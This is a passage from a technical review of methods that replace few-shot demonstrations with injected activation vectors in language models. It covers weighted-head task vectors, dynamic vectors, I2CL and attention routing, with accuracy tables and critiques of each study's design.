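The researchers tested GPT-J on 15 tasks with 256 queries each and counted an answer as correct if its first token matched. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on five of the tasks and the average over all 15, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Task | No vector | Function vector | In-context vector | Weighted-head task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product to company | 0.0% | 29.3% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
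| English to French | 0.0% | 23.4% | 40.2% | 53.5% |
| Person to occupation | 0.0% | 4.3% | 17.2% | 36.3% |
| Person to sport | 0.0% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 16.0% |
| Find the place name in a sentence | 6.6% | 37.9% | 26.4% | 27.3% |
| Average of 15 tasks | 3.2% | 24.5% | 31.1% | 41.2% |

The weighted-head task vector was also the most accurate when added to five-shot prompts. It averaged 65.6%, against 55.2% for the in-context vector, 53.3% for the function vector and 42.5% for the prompt alone. Across both kinds of prompt, it ranked first in 29 of 30 comparisons, 19 of them by a statistically significant margin. The exception was place names, shown in the table.

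These scores don't convert into recovery fractions. The paper describes its text tests as using shuffled labels, so the five-shot prompts probably had mismatched answers. GPT-J alone scored 37.5% on antonyms with these prompts, compared with 59.2% with ten correct demonstrations in the state vector experiments. The five-shot gains therefore measure how well a vector compensates for wrong answers in the prompt, and they don't show that it beats correct demonstrations.

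The comparison is also unequal because the weighted-head task vector used thousands of labelled training samples per task, far more than the competing methods did. The paper doesn't describe holding out test words for the language tasks, which is a flaw, though 448 weights are too few to memorise thousands of word pairs.

It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from the weights, because the method both trains them and injects a vector at every layer. The in-context vector also acts at every layer, and it beat the function vector on 14 of the 15 tasks, though Brumley and colleagues found the reverse on exact-answer tasks. The method's developers credit the in-context vector's success to its use of a different vector for each layer. A control with every weight fixed at 1 would have separated the two changes, but they don't report one.

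### The regression benchmark

The researchers used regression to test whether a vector can hold a task that doesn't involve words. They trained small GPT-2 models (9.5 million weights, 12 layers of eight heads) from scratch on prompts of the form $x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2), \dots, x_{\text{query}}$, where each $x$ is a list of 20 numbers. In the simplest case, $f(x) = w^\top x$, and the researchers drew a new random $w$, which defines the task, for every prompt. They also used sparse linear functions, where only three entries of $w$ are non-zero, and functions computed by small two-layer neural networks.

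To block in-context learning, the experiments used prompts longer than any in training. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in a sequence. The models had room for 101 examples, but on both kinds of linear function they were trained on at most 41, so the vectors for later positions stayed untrained, and error rises past 41 examples. For the neural-network functions, the models had room for 201 examples and were trained on at most 101. Shuffling the outputs wouldn't work here, because a model trained only on linear functions makes predictions that assume a linear relation, and shuffled outputs contradict that assumption instead of just hiding the task.

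The researchers then trained the weights on prompts longer than the trained limit, minimising the squared error on the query:

$$\min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{f,x}\left[\left(\tilde{M}(p^f \mid v^f_1, \dots, v^f_L) - f(x_{\text{query}})\right)^2\right]$$

The errors appear only in plots, but the pattern is fairly clear. Training on prompts just past the model's trained limit made almost no difference. Training on prompts with 56 examples for linear functions, or 126 for the neural networks, kept the error on long prompts about as low as the unmodified model's error at that limit. Longer training prompts brought no significant further improvement.

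The rival vectors did much worse, even after the researchers tuned them. They built the function vector from 35 heads instead of 10, added it at three layers and placed dummy examples in the prompt. The tuned function vector helped a little on linear functions, but the in-context vector didn't help at all. When the researchers added random noise to the outputs in the test prompts, the function vector did considerably worse. The weighted-head task vector did as well as before, but needed longer training prompts (71 examples instead of 56).

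This result could also mean that the vector repairs the model rather than supplying the task. A long prompt still contains the 41 examples the model can read, so the information about $w$ is available. The disturbance from the untrained positions breaks the prediction, and a vector that cancelled this disturbance would lower the error without carrying $w$. The paper's finding that the last hidden state moves closer to that of the working model fits either explanation. The researchers reply that LoRA, with 196,608 trained numbers against 96 for the vector, gave no notable improvement after the same 2,000 steps. That makes simple fine-tuning less likely as an explanation, but a method that trains about 2,000 times as many numbers might need more steps.

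### Do the weights belong to the model?

The researchers hope that training recovers the "true" weights with which a transformer represents the task, but their results don't establish this. Training finds weights that raise the probability of the right labels, and these need not match anything in an ordinary few-shot run. In the example with two heads, the best weights are (3, −1), which subtract head B's output, whereas the model itself adds that output to the residual stream. The weights therefore don't measure how much the model relies on B.

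Different weights can also produce similar results. If a head in layer 5 and a head in layer 6 write in the same direction, only the sum of their weights matters to a first approximation, because the residual stream carries the earlier contribution forward. Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) would then score about equally well, and factors unrelated to the task would determine which of them training reaches.

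The trained weights support this doubt. The researchers plotted them and found that all lay between −3 and 3, with no meaningful pattern. They had drawn the starting values from a standard normal distribution, so nearly all of them were already in that range. According to the appendix, all experiments used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.00005, which moves each weight by at most roughly that amount per step. In 2,000 steps, a regression weight could have moved by about 0.1 from a starting value that was typically near 1 in size. If so, the final weights are mostly their random starting values. A remark in the main text implies a higher rate for regression, so this may overstate the problem. Repeating the training from several random starts and comparing the weights would settle the question.

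The regression results do answer a cruder form of the objection, that the weights store the answers. The same 96 weights serve every function in a class, and the researchers tested them on functions with different $w$. Because the weights don't change, any information specific to one function has to come from the head outputs or the prompt.

It's reasonable to conclude that more heads carry useful task information than a function vector includes, but this doesn't mean that all heads matter. Yang and colleagues, who train a vector without using head outputs, found that a small subset of key heads matters most to how that vector takes effect. The task could still be distributed across heads, but probably very unevenly.

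### Dynamic vector construction

The weighted-head task vector needs far more labelled data than a prompt normally contains. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demonstrations*, select parts of the attention output using only the 4 to 16 examples that would otherwise go into the prompt. They call the result a dynamic vector and build it as follows.

1. Take $N$ labelled examples and build $N$ prompts. Each example serves once as the query while the other $N-1$ serve as demonstrations.
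2. For each prompt, record the total attention output of every layer at the last token, after the layer has combined its heads. Average these outputs over the $N$ prompts.
3. Cut each layer's average into $S$ equal segments. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers per layer, so with $S = 32$, the number of heads, each segment has 128 numbers. With 32 layers, this makes 1,024 segments.
4. Choose which segments to inject, by the method described below.
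5. While the model processes a zero-shot query, change the matching slice of each chosen layer's attention output from $O$ to $\alpha O + \beta\mu$. Here $\mu$ is the stored segment, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ is 1 to keep the model's own output or 0 to replace it. The researchers try a few settings and keep the one with the lowest loss on the $N$ examples.

Step 4 is a choice between on and off for every segment, so ordinary gradient descent doesn't apply. The researchers use REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that needs only a score for each attempt. Every segment starts with a probability $p = 0.5$ of being on. At each step the method draws a random on-off pattern, injects the segments that are on, and measures the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the labelled examples. It then updates each probability:

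$$p \leftarrow p - \eta\,\frac{m - p}{p(1-p)}\,\mathcal{L}$$

where $m$ is 1 if the segment was on and 0 if it was off, and $\eta$ is the step size. If the segment was on, which happens with probability $p$, the change is $-\eta\mathcal{L}/p$. If it was off, the change is $+\eta\mathcal{L}/(1-p)$. The expected change is therefore $\eta(\mathcal{L}_{\text{off}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{on}})$, the step size times the difference between the average loss without the segment and the average loss with it. Segments that help become more likely, and segments that hurt become less likely. At the end, the method keeps the segments with the highest probabilities, and the sum of all the probabilities decides how many to keep.

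This estimate is very noisy because around 500 other segments switch on or off in the same attempt. The method also sets more than a thousand switches using as few as four labelled examples, so fitting the labels is at least as serious a concern as it is with trained weights.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on three models with about 7 billion weights each (Llama 2, Qwen2 and DeepSeek). They used six classification tasks, two on sarcasm and one each on film-review sentiment, drug side effects, news topics and question types. The table gives accuracy averaged over models and tasks.

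| Labelled examples | Few-shot prompt | LoRA | Dynamic vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 55.5% |
| 8 | 56.1% | 46.3% | 60.9% |
| 16 | 65.0% | 52.7% | 65.1% |

With eight examples, most of the dynamic vector's gain over the few-shot prompt comes from one task, detecting sarcastic headlines. On this yes-or-no task, the few-shot prompt scored between 24% and 35%, well below chance, which suggests that the models often gave something other than one of the two labels. The dynamic vector scored about 50%. On the other five tasks, the few-shot prompt averaged 61.8% and the dynamic vector averaged 63.0%.

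Results on individual tasks were erratic. With four examples, Llama 2 classified 90.2% of film reviews correctly from the prompt but only 55.6% with the vector. With 16 examples, Qwen2 scored 79.6% on the other sarcasm task from the prompt and 50.5% with the vector, probably because it gave nearly every query the same answer. Cai and colleagues saw this kind of collapse in other settings. On six word tasks such as antonyms and translation, the vector mostly matched the prompt or scored somewhat lower. The vector's advantage in running time was much clearer. On Llama 2, the classification tests took 6 minutes with the vector and 30 minutes with eight-shot prompts.

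On Llama 2 with eight examples, the dynamic vector scored 60.5%, the function vector 45.5% and the task vector 22.5%. The task vector scored under 30% even on two-way questions, although the researchers chose its layer by test accuracy, so that baseline was probably faulty. The most informative comparison is with a method from work on image-and-text models that averages the outputs of selected heads and puts the averages back in place. It scored 58.3%, about two points below the dynamic vector.

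Two of the paper's ablations bear on whether the task is distributed. Averaged over three tasks and all three models, injecting whole layers ($S = 1$) gave 53.2%. Using 16 segments per layer on Llama 2, and half as many segments as heads on the other models, gave 63.4%. Using as many segments as heads gave 64.8%, and twice as many gave 66.4%. Being able to leave out parts of a layer clearly helps, but finer segments also mean more switches to fit. A segment also isn't a head, because the layer has already mixed its heads together and any head can write to any segment, so these results don't identify which heads carry the task.

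The other ablation compares ways of averaging. On Llama 2, accuracy was 60.5% with the rotation in step 1, 55.7% with a single prompt, 48.8% when averaging over 50 randomly shuffled prompts, and 42.6% when averaging over 100. The drop is surprising given how much averaging helped the state vector, and Cai and colleagues suggest that too many prompts dilute the task signal. The benefit of rotation can't be confirmed on the other two models, because their rotation rows in that table repeat the few-shot accuracies from the main results.

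They also tested whether the chosen positions work only for the vector they were fitted to. They kept the positions learned from one set of examples and rebuilt the segments from a set of a different size. With positions from 16 examples and segments from eight, Llama 2's score (the average of accuracy and F1, another measure of classification quality) was 92.2 on film reviews, against 89.9 when both came from the same 16. But with positions from eight examples and segments from 16, the score on drug side effects was 42.0, against 67.4 when both came from the same eight. The positions transfer on some tasks and not on others, so they depend partly on the model and the task, and partly on the particular examples they were fitted to.

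### Demonstrations that each carry part of the rule

Choosing heads and weights assumes that the last token of a few-shot prompt has already gathered the whole task. Evidence suggests that this is true only for some tasks. In a prompt such as "Japan → Tokyo, Egypt → Cairo, France →", the model first moves information from each demonstration to its answer, "Tokyo" or "Cairo". The activations there form a local task vector, which represents the rule abstractly, as far as that one demonstration shows it. This fits Todd and colleagues' finding that the heads in a function vector attend mainly to the demonstrations' outputs.

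For tasks like capitals, one demonstration shows most of the rule, and the local vectors converge in later layers into a single global vector, which a mean-activation task vector captures. In categorisation tasks, the model needs several demonstrations to infer the full rule. For example, in the prompt "sparrow → foo, tulip → bar, truck → baz, oak →", the "tulip" demonstration shows roughly what "bar" means but not what "foo" or "baz" mean. The local vectors in such tasks don't merge, so there is no single global vector to extract.

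Dong and colleagues treat a task vector as a linear combination of the demonstrations before it, and their simplified model shows why merging can destroy a rule. Take two demonstrations, one that maps (1, 0) to (0, 1) and one that maps (0, 1) to (1, 0). If the model keeps them apart, the matrix it estimates is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

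which swaps the two entries, as it should. Averaging the demonstrations first gives one demonstration that maps (½, ½) to (½, ½), and the matrix becomes

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12 & \tfrac12\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac14 & \tfrac14\\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac14\end{pmatrix}$$

which returns (¼, ¼) for both inputs. The average still contains something from each demonstration, but it no longer records which output went with which input.

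In a few-shot run, the attention heads at the query's position can attend more to "tulip → bar" when the query is "oak" and more to "truck → baz" when it is "bicycle". The weighted-head task vector and the dynamic vector both store an average over prompts with different queries, so they mix information from these demonstrations before the model sees the real query. Better head weights wouldn't fix this. To keep the demonstrations separate, a method would have to store a vector for each one and let the query attend to those vectors.

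## The case for a distributed task: injecting demonstration vectors at every layer

A few-shot prompt affects a model at every layer, because each layer's attention heads can draw on the demonstrations again. A mean-activation task vector or a function vector replaces these effects with one change at one layer. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Li and colleagues argue that one layer is too few, because demonstrations contribute at every level of abstraction. Their method, I2CL, stores each layer's activations from the demonstrations and mixes them back in at every layer while the model processes the query.

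I2CL processes the demonstrations one at a time but then averages the results, so "tulip → bar" still can't influence the answer to the query "oak" more than "truck → baz" does. It tests a different explanation for the shortfall, that the earlier methods inject their vectors in too few places.

### How I2CL works

The first stage builds the stored activations.

1. Take $N$ labelled examples, usually five per class, and run the model on each one alone, in a form such as "Review: (sentence) Sentiment: positive".
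2. At the last token, record the attention output $\mathbf{a}_{i,\ell}$ and the MLP output $\mathbf{m}_{i,\ell}$ of every layer $\ell$ for each example $i$.
3. Average each of them over the examples:

$$\bar{\mathbf{a}}_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{a}_{i,\ell}, \qquad \bar{\mathbf{m}}_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{m}_{i,\ell}$$

These averages, two per layer, make up the context vector. For Llama 2 7B it has 262,144 numbers, however many demonstrations are used, and takes up as much memory as the cache for a single prompt token.

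Because the model processes each example separately, the activations can't reflect comparisons between examples, but they do reflect the labels. When Li and colleagues averaged each class separately, the resulting vectors formed distinct groups on most tasks. This is a good reason to use equal numbers of examples per class, since an average made mostly from positive reviews would probably push the model towards "positive".

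In the second stage, the model processes the query without demonstrations, but every layer mixes its own outputs with the stored ones:

$$\mathbf{h}_\ell = \mathbf{h}_{\ell-1} + \left(\lambda^a_\ell\,\bar{\mathbf{a}}_\ell + \beta^a_\ell\,\mathbf{a}_\ell\right) + \left(\lambda^m_\ell\,\bar{\mathbf{m}}_\ell + \beta^m_\ell\,\mathbf{m}_\ell\right)$$

$\mathbf{a}_\ell$ and $\mathbf{m}_\ell$ are the layer's outputs for the current token of the query. The two $\lambda$ scalars weight the stored averages, and the two $\beta$ scalars weight the model's own outputs. Setting every $\lambda$ to 0 and every $\beta$ to 1 gives the ordinary zero-shot run. The method applies the same scalars and averages to every token. A model with $L$ layers has $4L$ scalars, or 128 for Llama 2 7B.

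Once the scalars are fixed, $\lambda^a_\ell\bar{\mathbf{a}}_\ell$ and $\lambda^m_\ell\bar{\mathbf{m}}_\ell$ are the same for every query, so I2CL adds one fixed vector per layer and rescales what the model already computes. This takes little computation, only a few multiplications and additions per token.

### Fitting the scalars

Other methods leave the strength of an injection to trial and error. Li and colleagues instead start every $\lambda$ at 0.1 and every $\beta$ at 1, and adjust them by gradient descent to minimise

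$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the input and label of demonstration $i$, and $P$ is the probability that the model, with the stored averages mixed in, gives to the correct label when it sees only the input. The demonstrations that built the context vector also serve as the training data, so the method needs no further labels. A hundred passes over them take one or two minutes on a single data-centre GPU.

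Using the same examples to build the context vector and to train the scalars can make the loss lower than it will be on new queries. With ten film reviews, a tenth of the context vector comes from the review whose label is being predicted.

To limit overfitting, the researchers add random noise to the hidden state during fitting, once after each layer's attention step and once after its MLP step:

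$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \gamma\,\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\boldsymbol{\eta}, \qquad \boldsymbol{\eta}\sim\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{0},\mathbf{I})$$

The scalars then have to work across a small neighbourhood of activations, not just the exact ones that a few examples produce. With $\gamma = 0.001$, the added noise is about 6% as long as the hidden state, because $\boldsymbol{\eta}$ has 4,096 entries of typical size 1 and so a length of about 64. This noise raised average accuracy on Llama 2 7B from 72.23% to 75.12%. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the noise is about 64% as long as the hidden state, and accuracy fell to 40.53%, below the zero-shot accuracy of 58.13%. Li and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.001$ for all tasks and models.

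### Accuracy, and the task that drives it

The main test used Llama 2 7B and the nine classification tasks on which the mean-activation task vector had recovered 44% of the few-shot gain. The figures are averages over five random draws of the demonstrations.

| Task | Zero-shot | Few-shot | I2CL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 83.0% | 94.4% | 87.7% |
| Film-review sentiment (MR) | 73.6% | 93.2% | 87.7% |
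| Five-way sentiment (SST-5) | 27.0% | 41.7% | 39.1% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 50.0% | 77.3% | 78.6% |
| News topic (AGNews) | 70.2% | 85.7% | 85.5% |
| Encyclopedia topic (DBPedia) | 72.0% | 96.6% | 90.2% |
| Emotion in dialogue (EmoC) | 41.8% | 75.5% | 63.7% |
| Hate speech | 54.2% | 70.2% | 69.9% |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 51.4% | 52.6% | 73.8% |
| Average | 58.13% | 76.37% | 75.12% |

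On average, I2CL recovers 16.99 of the 18.24 points that the demonstrations add (93%). It also beats the task vector (66.16%) and an adapted in-context vector (64.44%) on every task.

However, the near-parity with few-shot prompting depends heavily on Subj, where demonstrations hardly help but I2CL gains 22 points. In the average, that gain offsets losses on other datasets, such as 12 points on emotions and six or seven on encyclopedia topics and SST-2. Without Subj, the averages are 59.0% for zero-shot, 79.3% for few-shot and 75.3% for I2CL. The recovery fraction falls to 80%, which is well short of parity but still nearly twice the task vector's figure.

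The surplus on Subj probably comes from the fitting step, which trains on the labels directly. Li and colleagues also ran I2CL with the demonstrations still in the prompt, on eight of the tasks. Average accuracy rose from 75.2% for the prompt alone to 82.0%. Subj went from 52.6% to 89.8%, which accounts for about two thirds of the rise, and hate speech gained 11 points. On tasks where the prompt already worked well, such as film reviews, the combination added nothing. I2CL therefore both recovers what the demonstrations contribute and corrects the model where they fail, and the recovery fraction mixes these two effects.

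Results on other models are similar or better. On GPT-J, I2CL averaged 68.07% and few-shot prompting 68.14%, but leaving out Subj again lowers the recovery fraction, to 78%. On Llama 3 8B, I2CL and few-shot prompting both averaged about 72.2%, up from 53.5% zero-shot. (The paper prints averages above 81%, apparently because it divides the sum of nine scores by eight.) The Llama result does not depend on a single task, since I2CL still recovers 93% without hate speech, its best task relative to the prompt.

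An independent test found much weaker results for I2CL. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (Woo, Shin and Hwang, 2026) compared many such methods on 12 classification and multiple-choice datasets and newer models. On the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, the zero-shot prompt scored 73.5%, I2CL 74.6% and the few-shot prompt 78.6%, so I2CL recovered 22% of the few-shot gain. It recovered 9% on Gemma 2 27B and 52% on Qwen3.5 0.8B.

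This may be because I2CL helped on some tasks and hurt on others. On Llama 3.2 3B, it recovered almost the whole gain on news topics (58.8% to 83.3%) and question types (62.0% to 79.5%), both of which were in the original test. But it lowered accuracy on commonsense questions (76.6% to 68.8%) and on checking factual claims (79.2% to 72.8%), which the unaided model already did fairly well.

In the original paper, I2CL with random noise in place of the context vector averaged 34.61%, far below zero-shot accuracy. Fitting could have recovered zero-shot accuracy by returning the scalars to $\lambda = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, but it doesn't reliably do so. This baseline shows that injecting the wrong vectors is harmful, but not how much of I2CL's gain comes from the content of the right ones. A run with every $\lambda$ held at 0 and only the $\beta$ scalars fitted would be more informative, but Li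 and colleagues don't report one.

### Which layers, outputs and tokens matter

Li and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on Llama 2 7B. Each row shows the average over the nine tasks.

| Version of I2CL | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 75.12% |
| Early third of the layers only | 58.18% |
| Middle third only | 64.07% |
| Late third only | 64.03% |
| MLP outputs only | 70.27% |
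| Attention outputs only | 66.97% |
| Hidden states instead of outputs | 56.80% |
| Last token only | 66.75% |
| First token only | 62.14% |
| One random token only | 59.86% |

The layer results are the best evidence for injecting at every layer. Injecting at only the early, middle or late third of the layers gains 0.05, 5.94 or 5.90 points over the zero-shot prompt. Injecting at all layers gains 17 points, more than the sum of those separate gains, which is about 12. The early third gains almost nothing by itself, possibly because an early injection helps only when later layers carry it forward. But the full version also has three times as many fitted scalars as each of the others, which may explain part of the difference.

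The MLP outputs matter more than the attention outputs, the only ones function vectors use. Li and colleagues suggest that MLPs add information stored in the model's weights. If an MLP turns a signal like "this looks like a sentiment task" into something more specific, its output may represent the task more directly than the attention output does. The two gains, 12.1 and 8.8 points, add up to more than the full method's 17, so the two kinds of output overlap. This makes sense because an MLP takes as input a hidden state that includes the attention output.

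Injecting hidden states at every layer fails because it adds the same information many times. The hidden state after layer 20, for example, contains the outputs of layers 1 to 20. In a 32-layer model, the output of layer 1 is therefore added 32 times and the output of layer 32 only once. Li and colleagues think this accumulation makes the scalars hard to fit.

When I2CL injects at every layer but only at the last token, it scores 66.75%. The task vector, which acts on the last token at one layer, scored 66.16% on the same tasks, so the 31 extra layers and 128 fitted scalars add only 0.59 percentage points. This complicates the case for injecting at every layer, because most of I2CL's advantage appears only when it also changes the query's other tokens.

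This is plausible because the demonstrations affect more than the last token. In an ordinary few-shot run, the query comes after the demonstrations, so the hidden states of its words also reflect the task. Later layers then copy information from those words to the last token. A vector injected only at the last token leaves the hidden states of the query words as they would be in a zero-shot prompt. The evidence favours a task representation spread over both layers and token positions, and earlier explanations mostly left out the positions.

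Li and colleagues also suggest that giving each attention head its own strength might improve I2CL. Woo and colleagues tested a later method, SITE, which fits one coefficient per head to blend the head's current output with a stored one. SITE averaged 77.9% on Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 74.6% for I2CL, and also beat I2CL by 2.4 points on Gemma 2 27B and 4.5 points on Qwen3.5 0.8B. Woo and colleagues kept each method's original settings, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

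### What negative coefficients do

The fitted scalars rose and fell from layer to layer, and some were negative. A negative $\lambda$ subtracts the stored average from the hidden state, and a $\beta$ between 0 and 1 weakens the model's own output.

Subtracting information from the demonstrations can remove something unwanted that an earlier layer added, such as the wording of the template. Negative weights on attention heads can cancel the prompt's format in the same way, but I2CL has only two stored vectors per layer. A layer with a negative coefficient may therefore still hold useful information about the task.

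Li and colleagues tested two restricted versions of the formula. The first added the context vector with a positive $\lambda$ and left the model's own output unchanged, and it reached 63.63% accuracy. The second used weights on the stored and current outputs that added up to one, multiplied by a positive scale factor, and it reached 71.39%. The unrestricted version reached 75.12%. They conclude that the method must be able both to delete information and to scale the two outputs independently.

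The first comparison forbids subtraction and fixes $\beta$ at 1 at the same time, so it doesn't separate these abilities. In the second, the formula permits a negative $\lambda$ as long as the two weights add up to one. Unless the researchers also kept $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the remaining gap of 3.7 points is weak evidence about subtraction. I think the need to rescale the model's own outputs is better supported.

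### Reusing the scalars on new demonstrations and new tasks

Li and colleagues tested whether the scalars work with demonstrations other than those used to fit them. They fitted the scalars once, then paired them with context vectors from five new sets of demonstrations, and accuracy held up well. The clearest figures come from an artificial task with no meaning to exploit, in which random strings have the label "A", random special characters "B" and random numbers "C". The zero-shot prompt scored 32.6%, about chance, and the few-shot prompt 66.2%. I2CL scored 86.5% with the original demonstrations and 86.4% with new ones. A user can therefore fit the scalars once per task and change the demonstrations afterwards.

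The fitted scalars also differ consistently between tasks. In a two-dimensional plot, runs on the same task formed tight clusters, and the only clusters that overlapped were those of SST-2 and MR, which both use film reviews from the same website. Applying the context vector and scalars from either of these tasks to the other improved on the zero-shot prompt. Transfer between less similar tasks, such as SST-2 and hate speech, often worked in only one direction.

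They then used the scalars to find related tasks, in four steps.

1. Build a context vector and fit scalars for the new task as usual.
2. Compare its scalars with those of each known task by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. Keep the tasks that score above 0.8.
3. Average the context vectors and the scalars of these tasks, giving more weight to the more similar ones.
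4. Fit the scalars again on the new task's demonstrations, starting from the averages and using the averaged context vector.

This raised accuracy from 39.1% to 43.2% on SST-5 and from 87.7% to 90.0% on MR, the only two tasks with more than one similar neighbour. The gains are about as large as the variation between runs, and both come from using other sentiment tasks to help with a sentiment task, which in effect gives the new task more labelled examples. The weighting in step 3 hardly matters, because with the chosen settings no task can have more than about 1.5 times the weight of another.

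The 128 scalars set how strongly each layer uses its stored average. They contain no directions in activation space and mean nothing without the context vectors they multiply. Similar weights for similar tasks are enough to explain the clusters, so the clusters don't show that the scalars encode what a task is.

### Changing attention instead of adding vectors

I2CL changes the outputs of attention but not the attention scores, which determine how much the model reads from each token. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), a different group from the developers of I2CL, argue in *Towards Generalizable Implicit In-Context Learning with Attention Routing* that this is why such vectors transfer poorly to new tasks. Their method, In-Context Routing (ICR), changes the attention scores. The paper later appeared at ICML as *Train Once, Reuse Everywhere*.

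In an attention head, each token $i$ has a vector $\mathbf{q}_i$ for what it looks for, and each token $j$ has a vector $\mathbf{k}_j$ for what it offers. Their product is the raw score $s_{ij}$ that goes into the softmax. ICR adds a term to each score:

$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + \gamma \sum_{p=1}^{8} \alpha_p\,(\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_p)(\mathbf{k}_j\cdot\mathbf{w}_p)$$

Each pair of directions $\mathbf{u}_p$ and $\mathbf{w}_p$ describes a kind of match. If token $i$ looks for something along $\mathbf{u}_p$ and token $j$ offers something along $\mathbf{w}_p$, a positive $\alpha_p$ makes $i$ attend more to $j$. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly a particular head follows the change. (It has nothing to do with the noise scale in I2CL.)

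To find the directions, the researchers ran 30,000 few-shot prompts from five datasets (AGNews, SST-2, TREC, and the multiple-choice sets CSQA and PIQA) and recorded both vectors for the last token at each layer. They then used principal component analysis to extract eight main directions for each. Pooling the datasets should favour directions that few-shot prompts have in common, because only one dataset's prompts contribute to a direction specific to that dataset.

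A small trained network, the router, then chooses $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ for each query. A frozen text encoder turns the query into a vector, which the router maps to values for each layer and head. The researchers trained the router on 25,000 labelled queries, 5,000 from each dataset, without demonstrations or changes to the language model. Besides the usual loss on the correct label, they penalised large values and any answer less confident than the zero-shot one. The adjustment applies only to the last third of the layers.

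They tested ICR on the five training datasets and seven others, with up to 500 queries per dataset. The table gives averages calculated from the paper's scores.

| Model | Datasets | Zero-shot | Few-shot | I2CL | ICR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Five seen | 55.4% | 75.7% | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | Seven unseen | 47.1% | 60.5% | 47.3% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Five seen | 68.6% | 82.3% | 79.0% | 81.3% |
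| Qwen2.5 7B | Seven unseen | 73.2% | 74.0% | 73.5% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Five seen | 66.9% | 76.0% | 71.6% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Seven unseen | 59.5% | 65.9% | 55.4% | 62.4% |

ICR beats I2CL in every row. On the seen datasets, ICR recovers 61% of the few-shot gain on Llama 2 7B (I2CL recovers 52%), 93% on Qwen2.5 (75%) and slightly over 100% on Llama 3.1 (52%). But the router used 25,000 labelled examples, whereas I2CL normally fits its scalars on a few dozen at most.

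The unseen datasets are the more interesting test because ICR uses no labels from them. It did at least as well as the zero-shot prompt on all of them. The few-shot figures there aren't a normal baseline because the demonstrations came from the five seen datasets, not the task being tested. The comparison with I2CL is also hard to interpret because, according to an appendix, vector methods are not directly applicable to datasets without labelled demonstrations, yet the main results include I2CL on all seven.

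Some of the unseen datasets are also close to the training data. On MR, which shares its source with SST-2, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 64.4% to 89.4%, accounting for more than half of that model's gain on unseen datasets. On the four datasets least like the training data, which cover causal reasoning, claim checking, science questions and inference between sentences, ICR gained 5.2 points on Llama 2 7B and only about two on each of the other models. ICR seems to have some general benefit, but it is small on newer models.

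An ablation on Llama 2 7B helps to separate the effect of training the router from the effect of the extracted directions. When the researchers replaced those directions with random ones and trained the router as before, accuracy on the seen datasets was 63.9%, which kept about 70% of the gain over the zero-shot prompt. The gain on the unseen datasets almost disappeared. Most of the improvement on seen datasets therefore comes from supervised training, while the few-shot directions matter for transfer to unseen datasets.

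The prompt contains no demonstrations, so however good ICR's directions are, changing attention can only redirect the model among the tokens of the query. It can't supply a rule that the model doesn't already know. An arbitrary mapping such as "plants are bar" would have to come from the router's training, and the router hasn't been trained on a new task.

The layer results for ICR are the opposite of those for I2CL. On the seen datasets, changing attention in the last third of the layers gave 67.7%, in the middle third 60.3%, in the first third 40.6%, and in all layers 48.6%, which is below the zero-shot 55.4%. The researchers attribute this to the softmax, which can turn a small change in scores into a large change in attention weights, and errors in early layers then spread through the rest of the model. Adding a small vector to a layer's output has a more predictable effect. The benefit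 of intervening at every layer is thus a finding about added vectors, and it doesn't show that every layer needs the same information about the task.

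## The case for training the vector by gradient descent

All the methods described so far start from activations that the model produced while reading demonstrations. Some also train a few scalar weights, but these only rescale the recorded activations. I2CL can move a layer's output along two stored directions, and the weighted-head task vector can only combine the 16 head outputs of a GPT-J layer. The hidden state has 4,096 entries, so both methods search a tiny part of the space of possible vectors. If no vector in that part does the task well, tuning the weights won't help.

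Yang and colleagues think task vectors fall short mainly because an extracted vector inherits the faults of the few-shot activations it comes from. They replace it with a learned task vector that doesn't use those activations. They add a trainable vector to the hidden state of a zero-shot query and adjust every entry by gradient descent until the model gives the right label.

Training a vector is an older idea than extracting one from demonstrations. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) trained one vector per sentence so that a frozen model would reproduce that sentence. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Dunefsky and Cohan on optimized steering vectors as motivation.

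A trained vector can differ from an extracted one even when both work. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that learns that a codename such as "City 12345" stands for London. The obvious vector to add to the codename is the activations of "London" minus those of the codename, and this works well in early layers. The trained vector points in a very different direction, and vectors trained from different random seeds also differ noticeably from one another. Evidently, several directions can have the same effect.

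### How the training works

The training adjusts the vector $\theta$ to minimise

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta, \mathbb{L}, \mathbb{P})$$

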